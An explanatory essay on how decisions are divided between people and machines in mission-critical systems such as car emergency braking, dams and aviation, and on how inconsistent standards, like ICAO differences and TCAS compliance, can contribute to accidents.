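# How poorly divided decisions between people and machines, and inconsistent standards, contribute to failures in mission-critical systems

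## Decisions shared between people and machines

A mission-critical system is one whose failure ends the activity it serves or endangers lives, such as an airliner, a power grid, an air-defence battery or a nuclear plant. People and machines now run nearly all such systems together. An autopilot holds the course that a pilot has chosen. On a power grid, a control-room operator decides which power stations should start up, while protective relays cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second without human approval.

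Decision allocation is the assignment of each decision in a system to a person, a machine or both, including who may overrule whom. A machine "decides" only in the sense that its output determines what happens next unless somebody intervenes. Engineers mostly use an older term, function allocation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts with whether complete automation of a task is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer is seldom yes to both, so designers divide most tasks between people and machines. Since the 1950s, they have used lists of what each does best as one guide.

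### A car that brakes by itself

Emergency braking in an ordinary car is a small example of a decision shared between a person and a machine. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets out nearly every step for systems that detect an imminent collision ahead and apply the brakes if the driver does not respond.

When a car travelling at 60 km/h approaches a stationary car in the same lane, its sensors detect the obstacle and its computer calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed. The system must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it starts to brake, or as soon as it detects the danger if it cannot predict the collision that early. It must then command a deceleration of at least 5.0 metres per second squared, a little over half of what a dry road allows. In the approval test, a car that starts at 60 km/h may still hit the obstacle at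 up to 35 km/h, but one that starts at 40 km/h or less must avoid it completely.

At the minimum braking rate, a vehicle takes about 1.4 seconds and 18 metres to slow from 60 to 35 km/h. It travels another 13 metres during the 0.8 seconds of warning, so the warning comes roughly 32 metres from the obstacle, and the machine brakes before many drivers could get a foot to the pedal. A 2026 proposal to amend the regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises, keeps both the 0.8-second warning and the minimum braking rate of 5.0 metres per second squared.

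The machine may begin braking without the driver's permission, but the driver can interrupt both the warning and the braking with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or working the indicator. Turning the system off is harder. If a manufacturer provides an off switch, it must take at least two deliberate actions to use and must not work above 10 km/h, and the system must come back on the next time the car starts. Together, these rules divide the decisions between driver and machine completely and fairly clearly.

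### Four stages of a task

It is tempting to ask whether a task "is automated" and expect a yes or no. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a more useful breakdown. They split a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them to a different extent:

1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
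4. carrying the action out

In the braking example, the machine does all four. Cameras or radar gather the information, the computer calculates the time to collision, software selects braking over doing nothing, and the brakes slow the car. Meanwhile, the driver does the same four things with eyes, brain and right foot. Because both can complete the task, someone has to decide which one prevails.

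Other equipment in the same car divides the stages differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which gets the speed limit from road signs, infrastructure signals or map data and alerts the driver when the car exceeds it. The driver must still be able to exceed the limit, so the machine handles the first two stages and the driver handles the last two.

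A person who makes decisions using information from a machine has more control when they can check that information independently. A driver who gets the speed limit from a machine, for example, is more or less in charge because they can also read the signs. Someone with no other source of information can decide only as well as the machine's information allows.

### Levels of automation, and the difference between approval and veto

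How much of a task the machine does is its level of automation. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and to the ten-level scale that came out of it. A later wording of the scale appears in the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 human-factors design standard of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. At the bottom the machine offers no help. At the top it acts with no human intervention. Four of the levels in between do most of the work in practice:

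- The machine suggests one course of action, and a person takes it or leaves it.
- The machine acts once a person has approved.
- The machine gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- The machine acts, then informs the person.

The second and third arrangements both let a person stop the machine before it acts, but they differ when the person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, overloaded, confused or too slow, a machine that needs approval does not act, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. Which is safer depends on which mistake is worse. Approval is the better design if acting wrongly would be catastrophic and waiting would do little harm. If waiting would itself be catastrophic, as it is 32 metres from a stationary car, a system that needed approval would be nearly useless.

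Emergency braking is therefore a veto system, but the veto is largely nominal until the braking starts, because the driver has only 0.8 seconds to object, or less if the danger appears suddenly. The time available for a veto matters as much as having one, and a document that only provides for a human veto omits it.

Machines can also veto people. Flight computers on some airliners refuse a pilot's command if it would stall the aircraft. The FAA chapter advises against automation that can veto a user who cannot override it, unless there is too little time for the user to decide. It also advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option. Automatic emergency braking in cars goes well beyond that. This breaks no rule, because the FAA standard covers aviation systems and not cars, but it shows that two sensible bodies can set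 very different limits on automation.

A single number on the scale cannot describe a whole system, because the degree of automation can differ across the four stages. Speed assistance, for example, is highly automated in gathering information, but the driver does all the braking. Calling it "level four", or any other number, would hide this difference, which an investigator needs to know.

### The documents that fix an allocation

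Standards also influence how designers divide decisions between people and machines. A standard here means any document or established practice that sets out what people or designers should do. Several kinds of standard usually apply to the same decision, and some are much more binding than others.

| Kind of standard | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments, by negotiation | The states that join it, which then act through their own law |
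| Law or regulation | A legislature, or an agency with powers from one | Everyone within its scope, usually with penalties |
| Technical standard | Engineering bodies, industry groups or agencies | Nobody by itself; companies, once a law or contract calls for it |
| Company procedure | The operator, such as an airline or grid company | Its staff, as a condition of their jobs |
| Equipment manual | The manufacturer | Often nobody, though pilots must obey the operating limits in an approved flight manual |
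| Training | The operator or a school, often to a regulator's syllabus | Nobody as a text, though a regulator may require people to pass it |

The UN regulation on emergency braking is annexed to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is an "if-fitted" rule, so a manufacturer who installs emergency braking and seeks approval must meet it, but any requirement to install the system comes from other laws. The European Union made emergency braking mandatory for cars and vans, gave drivers the right to override it, and treats approval under the UN regulations it lists as equivalent to its own. Australia has reached much the same result by a different method. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reprints the newer UN text as an appendix and strikes out the clauses on approval paperwork. It would apply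 to new models from November 2027 and to all new vehicles a year later.

The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement and writes its own rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the rule's history. Congress ordered a standard in 2021, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, issued one in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. Carmakers asked it to reconsider, and their trade association then went to a federal appeals court, where the case has been on hold since February 2025. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

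According to the same announcement, emergency braking is already standard on almost all light vehicles. American drivers therefore share the decision to brake with a machine years before the federal rule on how it must perform takes effect. For now, manufacturers' design choices largely determine how that decision is divided. Such practices often begin before there are binding rules, and sometimes the rules never follow.

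Even within one document, some provisions can be more binding than others. Under the FAA chapter, automated systems *shall* not remove the user from command, but they *should* make clear whether the person or the computer is meant to perform a task at a given moment. Regulators' guidance also falls between a requirement and a suggestion. As Dickerson and colleagues describe, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses guidance from 2012, whose main technical basis dates from 1983, to help review a reactor applicant's function allocation. A draft rule of October 2024 proposed to go further and require applicants to submit the allocation as part of their licensing documents.

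Procedures, manuals and training have the least legal authority but are closest to the event. The FAA chapter leaves it to company policy to guide people on when to use automation, with the final choice left to the user. It also calls for training in when to distrust the machine and how to take over from it. A person with a few seconds to act does what training and habit have made familiar, so if a pilot's training conflicts with an international rule, the training may have more effect on what the pilot does, despite its lower legal authority.

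### What an accident report is

Much of the evidence on whether people and machines share decisions well comes from accident investigations, which are easy to misread. Civil aviation has the most developed system for investigating accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an accident happens normally opens the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives and comment on the draft report before publication. Investigators secure the wreckage and recorders, interview witnesses, reconstruct the sequence of events, test rival explanations against it, and issue findings and safety recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, but in many countries the recipient must reply.

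Annex 13 gives accident investigations one purpose, to prevent further accidents, and expressly excludes apportioning blame or liability. One reason is that a controller or pilot who expects an interview to be used in court has good reason to say as little as possible. The other is that a court can stop once it has decided whether a particular person or company is answerable, while investigators trying to prevent the next accident must also ask why that person's mistake was possible, why nobody caught it, and why the equipment or the rules made it likely. Courts and prosecutors can still run their own cases alongside the investigation, and often do. In the United States, the law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of civil suits for damages.

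A contributing factor is a condition that investigators judge made an accident more likely or worse, without being its sole cause. Suppose a car with approved emergency braking hits a pedestrian on an unlit road at 50 km/h, and neither the driver nor the system braked. The United Nations performance figures for pedestrians apply in light of at least 2,000 lux, which means daylight, so the system may have met its standard and still missed the person. NHTSA reports that systems on 2025 models have trouble in low light. The manual may have mentioned this limitation on a page the driver never read, the driver may have been looking elsewhere, and the street lamps may have been out. An investigator could list all of these factors, since none rules out the others, but the list would not measure how much each contributed to the death.

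An investigator needs to know what the person and the machine each did, and when. The European Union requires new vehicles to carry an event data recorder that stores speed, braking and the activation of safety systems around the moment of a crash. Drivers cannot switch it off. The data are anonymous, and national authorities may obtain them only for accident research and analysis, which includes work on vehicle approvals. As in aviation, investigators get better evidence in exchange for limits on its use.

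Calling something a "contributing factor" is a judgement, usually about what would have happened without it, and investigators cannot rerun the accident to check. Investigating bodies also phrase these judgements differently. The US safety board names a "probable cause" and may add contributing factors, while others list causes at several levels. Arrangements are looser outside transport. The expert panel that reports on a large European blackout includes grid operators as well as regulators, so some members come from the industry under examination. Armed forces often investigate themselves and publish only part of what they find. A finding from an independent board with full access to the recorders deserves more weight than a company's account of its own failure, even when the two use the same words.

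## What makes an allocation of decisions a poor one

Accident investigators know the outcome when they judge a decision. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, warn that this knowledge biases their judgement, and that the quality of a decision is only loosely linked to the quality of its outcome. It is fairer to judge an allocation by asking questions its designers could have answered before anything went wrong.

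Four questions cover most of it. They apply to whoever holds the decision, person or machine:

- Authority: may they act, or must they wait for permission?
- Time: can they notice, understand, decide and act before it is too late?
- Information: do they know what matters to the decision?
- Skill: can they do it when called on, perhaps years after they last did?

An allocation is poor if the holder would fail any of these tests in conditions that the system will plausibly meet. If harm results partly from a poor allocation, it is an allocation failure. Many poor allocations never cause harm because those conditions never occur.

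### A dam at night

At a hypothetical river dam, a computer opens and closes the gates to keep the lake at a set level. One operator watches from a control room in the nearest town and can take over. During a storm the level sensor sticks, so the screen shows a steady lake and the computer leaves the gates shut. The lake is actually 120 centimetres below the top of the dam and rising 40 centimetres an hour, so it will spill over in three hours.

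The gates take half an hour to open far enough to stop the water from rising, and people downstream need an hour's warning before the release begins. Someone therefore has to decide within 90 minutes of the sensor sticking.

The operator's only other information comes from a gauge painted on the dam wall, which they check by camera every two hours. If the sensor sticks just after a check, they learn the true level at minute 120, half an hour too late. Company rules also require a duty engineer's permission to open the gates by hand, because a needless release could drown somebody. Getting permission at night takes another 20 minutes, so the decision comes at minute 140.

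Dropping the permission rule would not save the dam, because the operator would still act too late, at minute 120. Adding a second sensor would save it, with an alarm that rang whenever the two readings differed by 5 centimetres. The alarm would ring after about eight minutes, and even with the phone call, the operator could act at minute 28, with an hour to spare. An investigator who considered only the timing would report that the operator acted too late and miss the main defect, which was in the information the operator had.

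Whether an allocation is poor also depends on the operator's skill. Suppose the operator last opened the gates by hand in a drill three years ago, and opening them in the wrong order can jam them. With an hour to act, they can read the manual or call someone who knows the order, but five minutes is too short for either. Spare time can make up for a lack of recent practice, so designers cannot safely apply the tests one at a time.

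The computer, meanwhile, had the authority, the speed and the skill to open the gates perfectly. It failed on information alone.

The time a person needs to respond is easy to underestimate, because some of it passes before they start to act. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) cites an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving a control, and 1.35 seconds if they saw the ground instead. Those pilots knew that a problem was coming, and working out what a complicated plant is doing takes far longer. According to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), operators who ran industrial processes by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before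 their shift to get a feel for the process, which somebody who takes over suddenly from a machine cannot do.

Fitts and colleagues proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, and that decisions should be made close to where the information arises. Pilots know about ice on the wings and the fuel remaining, so they should make the flying decisions. Controllers on the ground know the traffic over a wide area, so they should plan its flow. The rule is sensible, but it does not settle who should decide when two people each have half of the information needed.

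### Who takes the blame

Suppose the dam company's rule book makes the operator responsible for the lake level at all times. After the flood, a newspaper could truthfully report that the operator responded 50 minutes late.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technological system.

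One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the operators the water level they needed, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted. The operators had the authority to stop the pumps, and they had time to reconsider, since the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, but they lacked correct information.

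Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she criticizes where attention went afterwards. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems and called for better design of the equipment that operators use, yet it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish chose two famous accidents to explain a concept, and they cannot show how common this pattern is. They do show that the statement "the operator failed to act correctly" can be true and still give little information about whether the operator could have acted correctly.

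Responsibility is separate from the four tests because blame comes after the event. Changing who answers for the flood does not give the operator a better view of the lake. Who takes the blame may still affect the next design, since a company that can count on blaming an operator has less reason to pay for a second sensor. Designers also cannot hand responsibility to the machine along with the task, because a machine has no sense of obligation and nobody can hold it to account. So a person may keep full responsibility for a decision after losing most of the power to make it. Woods and colleagues call this a responsibility-authority double bind.

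### Choosing by comparing abilities

The tests help to judge an allocation, but designers also need a way to make one. The familiar lists of what people and machines each do best go back to an eleven-entry list in a 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues, ten psychologists whom an American government body had asked to plan research for future air traffic control.

| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
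|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
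| Exercising judgement | |

On a literal reading, designers should automate whatever falls in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people.

Part of the left-hand column is out of date because, as Dickerson and colleagues observe, some modern systems match or beat people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. They suggest that the comparison may have no role in future allocations, which may need to depend on context and shift along a continuum. The psychologists of 1951 had warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

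A deeper objection to comparing people with machines holds regardless of progress in computing. To make the comparison, a designer must describe the person's task in terms that suit a machine. Once the description is exact enough, somebody can usually build a machine that does the task better, so the comparison tends to remove people altogether. Fitts later called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

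De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat it as a scientific theory and argue that it is simple, plausible and good at predicting what engineers automate, with routine work going to machines while diagnosis and planning stay with people. They say more detailed models cover narrower situations and often come only from laboratories. Their defence is fair within limits, but they also say that the list, as a theory, explains allocations engineers have already made and is not there to guide new ones. That concedes much of what the critics wanted, because a list can predict what engineers will do without showing that they are right to do it.

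### The jobs left over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what goes wrong when designers automate everything they can, often because they think operators are unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection for which nobody has planned much support. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

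Monitoring an automated process does not maintain the skills an operator needs to take control of it. An experienced operator can change a setting by hand with few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. After years of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsiness. They are also likely to take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

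A poor allocation can also keep operators from seeing that something is wrong. A good automatic controller corrects for small disturbances, so it can hide a growing fault until it can no longer compensate. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Gradual decline under strain, often a virtue in a person, makes a machine's failure harder to spot.

Monitoring a computer's decisions is also difficult. Designers usually install the computer because it decides faster, or weighs more factors, than a person can. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If people's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to evaluate them. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people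 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impossible, they need simulator practice, and because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. She added that companies that automate to save on operators may need the largest training budgets for their most successful systems, because the operators of those systems get the least practice.

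Fitts and colleagues had already said much of this in their 1951 report. They wrote that people are generally poor monitors, that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill at flying by hand, and that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They suggested reversing the usual arrangement, so that machines monitor people and stop them from breaking basic safety rules. Railways had long used a similar arrangement, in which people moved the traffic and mainly automatic equipment prevented collisions. De Winter and Dodou are right that later writers gave the report too little credit. Bainbridge's argument applies to designers who use the report's list without the discussion around it.

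### When the machine changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so dividing up the old job reveals little about the new one. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for Fitts's list.) They reject the idea, suggested by both the list and the leftover problem, that a job is a set of parts, some of which a machine can take away.

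Suppose, for example, that the dam's operator once lived beside it and wound the gates open by hand, walking past the painted gauge each time. Engineers then automated the winding, which a motor does better than a person by any measure, and moved the operator into town. The operator lost their view of the lake, although nobody had decided to take it away. Seeing the lake had been part of a task that seemed to consist only of turning a wheel, so comparing how well people and motors turn wheels would not have revealed the loss.

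Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should worry less about who does what and more about how people and machines can "get along together". Other researchers have replied that engineers still need to ask who does what, because somebody has to specify whether the computer or the operator opens the gate, and calling for cooperation does not answer that. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of cooperation are hard to prove wrong. A designer can combine the two positions by making a provisional division, working out what the person's job has become, and then running the four tests on that new job.

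*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a similar criticism of human factors specialists. It argues that they often treat variation in how people work as a defect that training, procedures and automation should control, although few of those measures would work without that variation. Procedures are the clearest case, because they cannot cover every event and companies rely on operators to notice and fill the gaps. Bainbridge had already remarked that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

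### Five requirements

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, tried to turn these criticisms into something a designer could use. They did not look for one best division, which they doubted exists for all types of operation. They asked what any acceptable division must satisfy, treating people and machines as members of one team:

1. Each member can perform each of its functions.
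2. Each member can perform all of its functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The division does not create more coordination than the team can manage.
4. The division suits the way the work unfolds over time.
5. Designers choose the division deliberately and early, before they build the technology and its displays.

A designer could check the first requirement with something like Fitts's list. The other requirements cover what the list leaves out. For example, automation tends to reduce a person's average workload, but it can also concentrate work at the worst moment. When an air traffic controller gives a highly automated airliner a new route, the crew may have to reprogram the flight computer, answer the controller and find the right charts all at once. This can overload them for a couple of minutes, even if they have little to do for most of the flight.

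Coordination can fail even when each person and machine does its own part well. In some aircraft, a pilot can control the nose angle by hand while an automatic throttle controls engine power. The two tasks are nominally separate, but angle and speed affect each other, so when the throttle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the angle.

These requirements expose problems that the four tests can miss, because each test covers one decision at a time. If the dam operator looks after six dams, the storm will probably reach several of them on the same night, and the operator will face several decisions at once. The drawback is that designers cannot check everything on paper. Feigh and Pritchett acknowledge that many of the important properties may appear only in detailed simulation or real operation, by which time changing the design costs much more.

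### What happens in experiments

The oldest relevant experiments tested how well people watch for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's studies of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial and had to report an occasional double-length jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge cites this work to claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. That is a strong reading, since the volunteers still caught most of the jumps, but missing even a few is a serious problem in a system where one missed signal could be fatal.

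In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer adviser, from none to full automation. When the adviser failed, people who had relied on more automation were slower to decide for themselves. They also had a poorer grasp of the situation, more in understanding what the facts meant than in noticing them. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people absorbing less when they watch decisions than when they make them. A clearer screen mostly helps people notice things, so it would not address the main difficulty.

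In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but when the automation failed, people performed worse and knew less about what was going on. These problems were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action, the second and third of the four stages of a task. A designer who wants people to be able to take over has some reason to automate no further than analysis, although routine work will be slower.

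Other studies concern automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's prompt instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known example in 1999. Students performed a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid missed roughly two in five of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed almost none of the same events. Students also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. Since the correct readings were on display, having the aid seems to have affected whether students looked at them.

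The effect of automation depends on how busy people are and what work the machine takes over from them, so less automation is not always safer. Bainbridge reviewed several early experiments with mixed results. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported that they planned less deeply when outside conditions were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. In a third, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the aid as well.

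### From the laboratory to the control room

Woods and colleagues doubted how much experiments on bias explain about disasters. Many of the experiments used college students doing artificial tasks, and the researchers had often not studied any disaster in detail. According to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), standard models of automation assume one person working with one machine on a narrow task. But a wildfire or a military operation involves several teams in different places, with incomplete information and goals that change as events unfold. People in such teams step into each other's roles when needed, so a colleague may catch what one person misses, unlike in an experiment where a student works alone.

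Laboratory studies could overstate or understate the problem. Student participants have little training and little at stake, which probably makes them worse than professionals at catching a machine's mistakes. But an experimenter has to make the automation fail within an hour or two to have anything to measure, while a real operator may wait years for the first serious failure and have far more reason to stop expecting one. Short experiments also cannot measure how skills fade over a decade, which was a large part of Bainbridge's worry.

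Experiments with professionals in realistic simulators are a better guide, and their results do not all match those of the student studies. In 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported work with licensed nuclear operators in a full control-room simulator that did not find the expected trade-off between good routine performance and poor performance after a failure. Such studies are expensive and have few participants, so they can easily miss a real effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to apply numbers from student experiments directly to power stations. The laboratory work gives designers good reason to suspect an allocation that leaves a person watching a machine choose and act, but they cannot use it to predict how often that person will fail.

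## How standards differ, and the argument that differences cause failures

The dam operator and the students in those experiments each worked under one set of rules. Pilots, grid controllers and ships' officers regularly deal with people and machines that follow different rules, at meeting points such as a border between two countries' airspace or a cable that joins two power grids. A division of decisions that works well inside each organisation can still fail there, because each side plans around what it expects the other to do.

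### Four kinds of inconsistency

Standards can be inconsistent in four ways, shown here with invented examples:

- Contradiction: one port tells ships meeting in a narrow channel to keep left, and the port at the other end tells them to keep right.
- Different limits: one railway stops its trains when the wind reaches 80 km/h, and the railway it connects to stops them at 100 km/h.
- A gap: one agency's rules cover drones up to 120 metres, another's cover aircraft above 300 metres, and nobody's cover the air in between.
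- Different application: two control rooms share a manual that says to report any "significant" fault, and one reports every alarm while the other reports only shutdowns.

A train driver can satisfy both wind limits by stopping when the wind reaches 80 km/h, but a ship cannot keep left and right at the same time. Anyone with both rule books can find contradictions and different limits. Gaps are harder to find because nothing is written about them. Differences in how people apply the rules aren't written down either, and finding them requires watching people work.

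### Differences that the law allows

Many differences are deliberate and lawful. Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention (formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944), states agree to work towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" wherever uniformity helps air navigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the convention created, writes the international standards.

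Article 38 lets any state depart from an ICAO standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary. The state does not need permission, but it must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice or say what it plans to do. ICAO's Council must then inform all the other states.

This freedom has limits. Over the high seas, only the international rules of the air apply. A pilot or aircraft whose certificate records a failure to meet an international standard needs each country's permission to enter. The convention does not cover military, customs and police aircraft, but states writing rules for those aircraft must have due regard for civil aircraft.

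The duty to notify under Article 38 covers only Standards. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013) distinguishes a Standard, for which uniformity is necessary for safety or regularity, from a Recommended Practice, for which it is desirable. The duty also doesn't cover ICAO's detailed operating procedures, including those for standard departure and arrival routes, but ICAO requires states to publish significant differences from these procedures in their own aeronautical handbooks. ICAO considers airlines and other operators responsible for knowing about the published differences.

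One typical, fairly mundane difference concerns electronic flight bags, the tablets that replace paper charts and manuals. An ICAO amendment required specific approval for them in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. This conflicted with European Union rules, so member states had to notify ICAO, according to an EU document that EU Monitor reproduces.

In practice, notices often arrive late or never. In 2013 ICAO called the state of reporting "far from satisfactory". It had published some of its printed lists of differences an average of 22 months after the amendment took effect, and was moving to an electronic system. At a seminar in 2018, ICAO reported fewer than 50 responses to its letters about amendments to the annex on border formalities, so it did not know how many states followed most of that annex.

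Other differences are unintentional. ICAO found that states could read some provisions in several ways, that translation could affect the meaning, and that newer standards often specify a result and leave the method open. A state can therefore believe it complies, file no notice of a difference, and still do something its neighbours do not expect. Slow adoption adds more differences. Aviation Business Journal's *IATA'S Long Shopping List Of Expectations For 42nd ICAO Assembly* reports that, before ICAO's 2025 assembly, the airline association IATA complained that certification delays and supply problems lead to exemptions and national differences.

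### The argument

The case that differences like these cause accidents has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To act together safely, each party needs to predict what the others, human or machine, will do.
2. Standards shape those predictions.
3. Standards differ.
4. Parties under different standards meet.
5. So some of them will act on false predictions, and accidents will follow.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) supports the first two premises. It argues that people must be able to predict one another to coordinate, and that rules and conventions help make this possible. Drivers on a motorway who have never met and share no goal beyond getting home can coordinate at high speed because they expect one another to follow the rules. Shared routines also let people draw conclusions from silence. If a colleague would normally speak up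 about a problem and says nothing, you conclude that there is no problem, which is a mistake if the colleague has learned a different routine. Klein and colleagues based this account on conversations, relay races, road traffic and football coaching. It explains how such a difference could cause an accident, but they did not measure how often this happens.

Suppose a railway line crosses a border and a power cut puts out all the signals. In the first country, computers drive the trains and stop them at any dark signal. In the second, drivers must pass dark signals at 30 km/h to keep the line moving. An automatic train from the first country crosses the border and stops at a dark signal. A driver from the second country, following behind, passes the previous signal at 30 km/h, expecting any train ahead to be moving too. The driver rounds a bend and sees the stationary train 60 metres ahead.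 With two seconds to react and brakes that slow the train by 0.5 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 86 metres to stop, so the trains collide.

The computer and the driver both did what their rules required. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended.

### Objections to the premises

Prediction matters less than the first premise suggests, because engineers can make it unnecessary. A concrete barrier down the middle of a motorway protects drivers whatever the oncoming traffic does. Air traffic controllers keep airliners miles apart so that no pilot has to guess another's next move. But barriers and distance cost money and reduce capacity, and sometimes they fail. The premise is most convincing when the parties are close together and have no time to talk.

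A bigger problem with the second premise is that crews often depart from written rules. Most airliners carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that instructs the crew to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how crews responded to 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. Crews followed 38% of them correctly and ignored, responded too weakly to or flew against 58%, according to Drozdowski and Michalski's summary in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*.

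Those figures somewhat overstate how often pilots disobeyed. ICAO's model assumes that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react, and a level aircraft needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who matched the model would just miss an eight-second deadline. Results were much better with a 12-second deadline, although crews still flew almost a third of the instructions incorrectly. *TCAS RA Survey*, which relies on pilots' own accounts, puts the share of instructions not followed lower, at about 11%, most often because the crew had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Whichever figure is closer to the truth, a pilot who used the rules to predict another crew's response would sometimes be wrong, even if every crew had the same rules.

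One reply is that settled practice counts as a standard too. If all of an airline's crews habitually ignore an instruction when they can see the other aircraft, that habit is the standard that matters. This is reasonable up to a point, but if every individual lapse counts as a "standard", every human error becomes an inconsistency and the argument can never be proved wrong. A practice should count only if a whole group follows it reliably enough for others to learn it. The premise holds better for machines, which usually follow the rules their designers gave them, although the people nearby may not know those rules.

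Standards differ, but the number of differences is a poor measure of danger. The rule on electronic flight bags, for example, affects who approves a tablet, which no other pilot needs to predict. ICAO tells states not to report procedures that are essentially similar to its own, and asks them to say whether a national rule exceeds the international one. Where two standards meet, a stricter rule that nobody expects can be as dangerous as a lax one. In the railway example, the more cautious rule left a stationary train on the line.

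As for the fourth premise, many systems that follow different standards never meet. The sea separates Britain's roads, where traffic keeps left, from France's, where it keeps right. The Chicago Convention requires every aircraft to follow the rules of the air of the country it is flying over, so visiting and local aircraft follow the same rules. However, visiting pilots bring their own training, habits and equipment, and the convention requires states to recognise foreign licences that meet the international minimum. The automatic train in the example likewise crossed the border with its home country's rule in its software. Different standards also meet wherever one country's controllers hand traffic to another's, and wherever military aircraft share the sky with civil ones.

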